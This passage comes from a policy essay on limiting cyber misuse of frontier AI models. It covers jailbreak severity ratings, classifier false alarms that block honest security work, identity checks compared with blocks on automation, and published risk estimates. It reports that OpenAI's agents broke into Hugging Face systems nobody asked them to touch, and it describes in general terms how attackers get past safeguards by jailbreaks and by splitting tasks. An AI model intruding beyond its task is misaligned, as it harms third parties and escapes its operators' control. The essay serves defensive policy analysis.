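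This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, and it would have helped in June. But as open-weight models improve, jailbreaks of closed models will be rated less severe even if nobody fixes them. Developers could also point to each other's weaknesses to excuse their own. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, doesn't let a developer excuse dangerous information on the grounds that another AI model provides it.

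A bigger problem is that the scale mainly measures whether a jailbreak helps experts. According to the argument about skilled labour, a model does harm by letting mediocre attackers run ordinary attacks in bulk. A jailbreak that let a novice use old techniques on 300 clinics would score high on breadth and ease, but an assessor who saw nothing new in the techniques might rate its capability gain at zero and stop there. The draft mentions repeated attacks at scale under breadth, which counts only if capability gain is above zero.

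It also matters who does the scoring. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to researchers who report jailbreaks but dispute how serious they are, choose their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act on reports. Anthropic now invites reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, and OpenAI has a team on call around the clock, but neither arrangement gives the researcher an independent judge.

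The industry is moving towards a common standard for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the scale security teams use for software vulnerabilities. The proposed ratings likewise take account of capability gains, scope and ease of use.

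### What honest users lose

A developer can make jailbreaks harder by blocking more requests, but this also blocks more honest users. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 by risk. Its classifiers should allow benign work, such as a clinic technician searching his logs for an intruder. Looking for flaws that other models could also find is low-risk, but Anthropic still blocks many such requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. It blocks all requests to write exploits, because it considers this work legitimate but too risky to allow without knowing who is asking. It also forbids uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as creating ransomware.

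The margin also blocks benign work. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the things Fable should allow, yet Hugging Face ran into blocks on Claude and Fable when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. By Anthropic's standard, that was a false alarm, probably because the records of an attack include material from the attack itself.

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly honest users if attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of malicious sessions and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 sessions, it would block 99 attackers and 999 honest users. Halving the false alarms would still leave about five honest users blocked for every attacker.

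False alarms also affect ordinary programmers, as with the classifier that Anthropic added before Fable's return. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks may interrupt tasks that seem unrelated to security, particularly during long agent runs. OpenAI did find Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but that result covers all sensitive topics, so it is weak evidence about security work.

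Developers have since loosened some of these limits. Anthropic reports that it greatly reduced cyber interruptions with Fable 5.1 and again with Fable 5.2, and at least one group of outside users noticed the first change. The Ruby on Rails team (2026), which develops a popular toolkit for building websites, compares models on 21 programming tasks and wrote in September that Fable 5.1 "does security work now". The model solved 58 of 63 runs, one more than Fable 5, for about half the cost.

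Both companies direct professionals whose work remains blocked to their verified tiers. At OpenAI, this helps less than it could, because Daybreak Blue barely changed how often Sol completed advanced requests.

The researcher can't tell from a percentage cut in interruptions how much of her own work a model will refuse. Oathout and colleagues suggest that testers score what the user asked for separately from what the model provided, and count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. If a developer published how often the same model refuses legitimate requests and how often it answers ones it should refuse, the researcher could see whether fewer interruptions came from a better classifier or a more lenient one.

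## Limits on users compared with limits on automation

Identity checks and safeguards both let some attackers through, so they can be compared by how many attacks each would still allow. As a first estimate, the number of attempted attacks equals the number of would-be attackers, times the share who get access to the model, times the number of attacks each of them can run with it. An identity check lowers the share who get access, and a block on automation lowers the number of attacks per person.

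### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 ordinary criminals want to use a model and each could run 50 attacks a year with it. An identity check admits 2% of them. A block on automation admits them all but limits each to 2 attacks a year, because they have to do most of the work themselves. Another 20 people who want to use the model are skilled operators working for a foreign state. Half of them pass the identity check because the state can supply front companies and convincing documents.

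| Limit | Attacks by 1,000 criminals | Attacks by 20 state operators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Identity check | 1,000 | 500 |
| Block on automation | 2,000 | 40 |
| Both, for every user | 40 | 20 |

The check works better against the criminals, and the block works far better against the state. The block leaves 2 attacks in every 50, or 4%, so the check is better only if it admits fewer than 4% of a group, whatever the group's size.

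Against the criminals, the check has only a narrow advantage over the block. If it admitted 5% of them, they would run 2,500 attacks, more than under the block. The block would also do better if an improved model let each criminal run more than 100 attacks without the block but still only 2 with it, which could easily happen as models get cheaper and faster. Against the state, the block has a much wider advantage. It loses that advantage only if the check keeps out all 20 operators, or if they get around the block so often that each still runs more than 25 attacks.

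The last row assumes that people who get past one limit are no more likely than anyone else to get past the other. But the 20 criminals who pass the check are probably among the most resourceful of the thousand. If all 20 can also get around the block, they run 1,000 attacks between them, the same number as with the check alone.

### What the formula leaves out

The check leaves fewer attacks across both groups than the block does, 1,500 compared with 2,040. But the block leaves less total damage if the average state attack does more than about 2.2 times as much damage as the average criminal one, as an attack on a power grid easily would.

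Holding an attacker to two attacks a year would hardly help against computer worms, because a single worm can do great damage. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, both after being released in 2017. A worm copies itself from machine to machine, so its author needs a model only while writing it. The hardest part to write is an exploit that takes over widely used software without anybody clicking on anything. To help against worms, a block on automation would have to stop the model from writing even one exploit, as Fable's does.

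Some attackers will switch to open-weight models. If half of the criminals that a limit affects download one and run 10 attacks each with it, the total rises to 5,900 under the check and 6,000 under the block. Both limits still prevent almost nine in ten attacks, but the choice between them makes little difference.

The formula also counts only people who mean harm, but a model working for an honest user can break into a system that nobody told it to touch, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If 10,000 honest professionals each gave the model 50 security tasks a year, and it did this once in every 1,000 tasks, there would be 500 more intrusions a year. An identity check would prevent none of them. If it happened once in every 500 tasks, the check's total for criminals and accidents would reach 2,000, the same as the block's, assuming that the block prevents every such accident.

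The block allows 460 fewer state attacks than the check does, but it also stops those 10,000 professionals from automating their defensive tests. If the automated tests would have prevented more than 460 attacks a year, or about one for every 22 professionals, the check would be the better choice even against the state, provided that honest people can pass it.

### What published risk models estimate

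Nobody has measured most of these quantities, but a few groups have estimated them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the calculation closest to the formula above. It starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year and estimates that offering a model like Mythos Preview through a public API would add about $68 billion. It then multiplies this by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model. The factor combines attackers' access, how much of the model's capability they can use, how many attacks they can run and how often monitoring misses them, plus an allowance for leaks.

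| Way of releasing the model | Exposure to low-skilled attackers | Exposure to state attackers | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safeguards | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| API for verified users | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

These estimates overwhelmingly favour verified access, even against states, but the last row covers more than an identity check. Anterola and colleagues assume that the check admits about 1% of low-skilled attackers and nearly all state attackers. Most of the reduction for states, to about a tenth, must therefore come from monitoring or from limits on what verified users can do. This agrees with the invented example, in which the check did little against a state. The estimate may also overstate the reduction from real programmes, because they loosen some limits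 for verified users.

The table also assumes fairly weak safeguards. With an exposure factor of 0.45, the 20 state operators in the example would run 450 attacks, compared with 500 under the check, so the block would lose nearly all its advantage. Tests of Fable suggest the best safeguards do better than this, at least against impatient attackers. Anterola and colleagues say the factors are their own assumptions, not measurements. They also leave out any benefit to defenders, and the $500 billion figure could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

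Their figures are more useful for showing who remains after a check. With a public API, the least skilled attackers cause 39% of the added damage, and gangs that extort large companies cause 27%. With verified access, the least skilled attackers' share falls to about 8% and the gangs' share rises to about half. The attackers who pass the check are those best able to use an unrestricted model, so a developer has reason to keep some limits on verified users too.

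Published estimates of the damage from rare, severe attacks differ. Anterola and colleagues attribute only about $0.25 billion of the added damage to attacks on hardened organisations, software suppliers and critical infrastructure, because they expect most newcomers to fail at such attacks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worms alone could add $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year if a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could write the necessary exploits with an open-weight model. If they are right, stopping the model from writing such exploits is more important than it would seem from the number of attacks.

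Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing to state espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. No single factor dominated, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change. On that evidence, blocking automation would reduce risk more by lowering attacks' chance of success than by reducing their number.

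However, most of these estimates came from an AI model simulating security experts in October 2025, before any model could finish AISI's simulated corporate network. Human experts also assessed one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and predicted a much larger increase in risk than the model did. The simulated experts reasoned that making more attempts would require more infrastructure and increase the risk of arrest. Anterola and colleagues warn that fully autonomous attacks could make the number of attacks depend on what the model can do rather than on how many people want to attack. The figure of fifty attacks per criminal would then be far too low, and the case for blocking automation would be much stronger.

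Researchers also disagree about which attackers safeguards stop. Halstead and Righetti surveyed about 20 security experts and forecasters, who expected safeguards mainly to hinder less skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume that safeguards reduce exposure to states slightly more. Both views are plausible, because a classifier can recognise a request for a zero-day more easily than a request for a persuasive email, but a state can pay people to find ways around the classifier. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a significant gap in knowledge about how the risk is spread among attackers, especially those below expert level. Without that information, nobody can say how many attacks an ordinary criminal would run.

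### Which failures each limit addresses

| Failure | Does checking users help? | Does limiting automation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | Only by making theft harder, through strict login rules | Yes, unless the developer has lifted the limit for that account |
| Insider at a verified organisation | Partly; the logs connect each request to a name | Yes, with the same exception |
| Jailbreak | Yes; fewer people can try, and banned users struggle to return | No, if the jailbreak defeats the block itself |
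| Task split into harmless-looking parts | Yes, if monitoring connects the parts to one person | Only if the classifiers examine the whole sequence or block single steps |
| Model exceeding its scope | No | Yes, through isolation and monitors that stop the model |

The exception in the first two rows is serious because accounts with the limits lifted are the most worth stealing. A developer therefore needs its strictest login rules and closest monitoring for those accounts.

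Anthropic expects automation to become a more important warning sign. So far, its most dangerous users have differed from the rest in the techniques they ask for. As AI-assisted attacks become common, it expects them to differ in the harness they use to connect the stages of an attack.

### Why developers combine the two

OpenAI has used both kinds of limit since February, when it strengthened safeguards for all users while testing easier access for verified defenders. In April it shifted towards checking users, as Axios noted at the time, but by September it was again tightening limits on the model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the limits on Astra to prevent some legitimate defensive work too.

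OpenAI and Anthropic now block dangerous cyber work by default and lift part of the block for verified users. This differs from the "both" row in the invented example, where everyone had to pass the check and still faced the block. With the example's numbers, the 980 criminals who fail the check can each use the public model for 2 attacks, and the 20 who pass can each run 50. The total is 2,960 attacks, more than either limit alone would allow.

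Developers have a good reason to accept the higher number, because most users of these models are not attackers. An identity check alone would require students to prove who they are before getting help with homework, while a block alone would prevent professional testers from doing their jobs. Using both measures together avoids these problems. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) also favours a middle course between public and closed release.

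A developer can reduce the total by lifting the block only partly. If verified users could run 10 attacks each instead of 50, the total would fall from 2,960 to 2,160. OpenAI says some safeguards can still apply in Daybreak Red. In the Codex app, approved members turn on reduced refusals only when they need them, so the standard safeguards still apply to their everyday programming. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access.

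### Where the default should lie

The developers still have to decide what an unverified user may do. By October, Anthropic allowed anyone to use its public models to review code, find vulnerabilities in their own source code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. But its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. Under those rules, the researcher could find the missing check in the clinics' software without being verified, but might need verification to prove the flaw was real.

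In its rules for Fable, Anthropic prohibited some techniques, including evading defences and copying data out of a network, although it acknowledged that defenders regularly use both. It reasoned that the prohibited techniques can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

The public model's default limits matter most to people who will never apply for verified access. A professional tester can spend an afternoon on the paperwork and get most of the blocks lifted. A technician who visits a clinic once a week probably won't apply, so he can use only what the public model allows. This is a strong reason to let the public model search logs and repair flaws freely, and to require verification only for work he rarely needs to do, such as writing exploits.

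### Whether anyone should run attacks unattended

It is harder to decide whether anyone outside the developer should have a model that can carry out a whole attack without supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer approved testers models that refuse little of the work involved. Zhuo and colleagues would keep such agents inside closed test ranges. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow access to the most capable systems through hosted services that identify users, log their activity and can cut them off. But it sets a capability limit above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules.

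The policy researchers who developed differential access suggested a compromise in which a few operators, perhaps in government, would use the strongest system to test other organisations' defences. Anthropic's rules for companies that serve customers are partly similar. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff operate the model and give customers only finished work, such as a report or patched code. It is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers would operate themselves.

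Supervision need not slow testers much. If a security company tested all 300 clinics and a person spent five minutes approving each test, the approvals would take 25 hours, or about three working days. That delay would be acceptable for an annual check, but after an urgent patch it could leave some clinics waiting while a thief with an open-weight model worked through the same list overnight.
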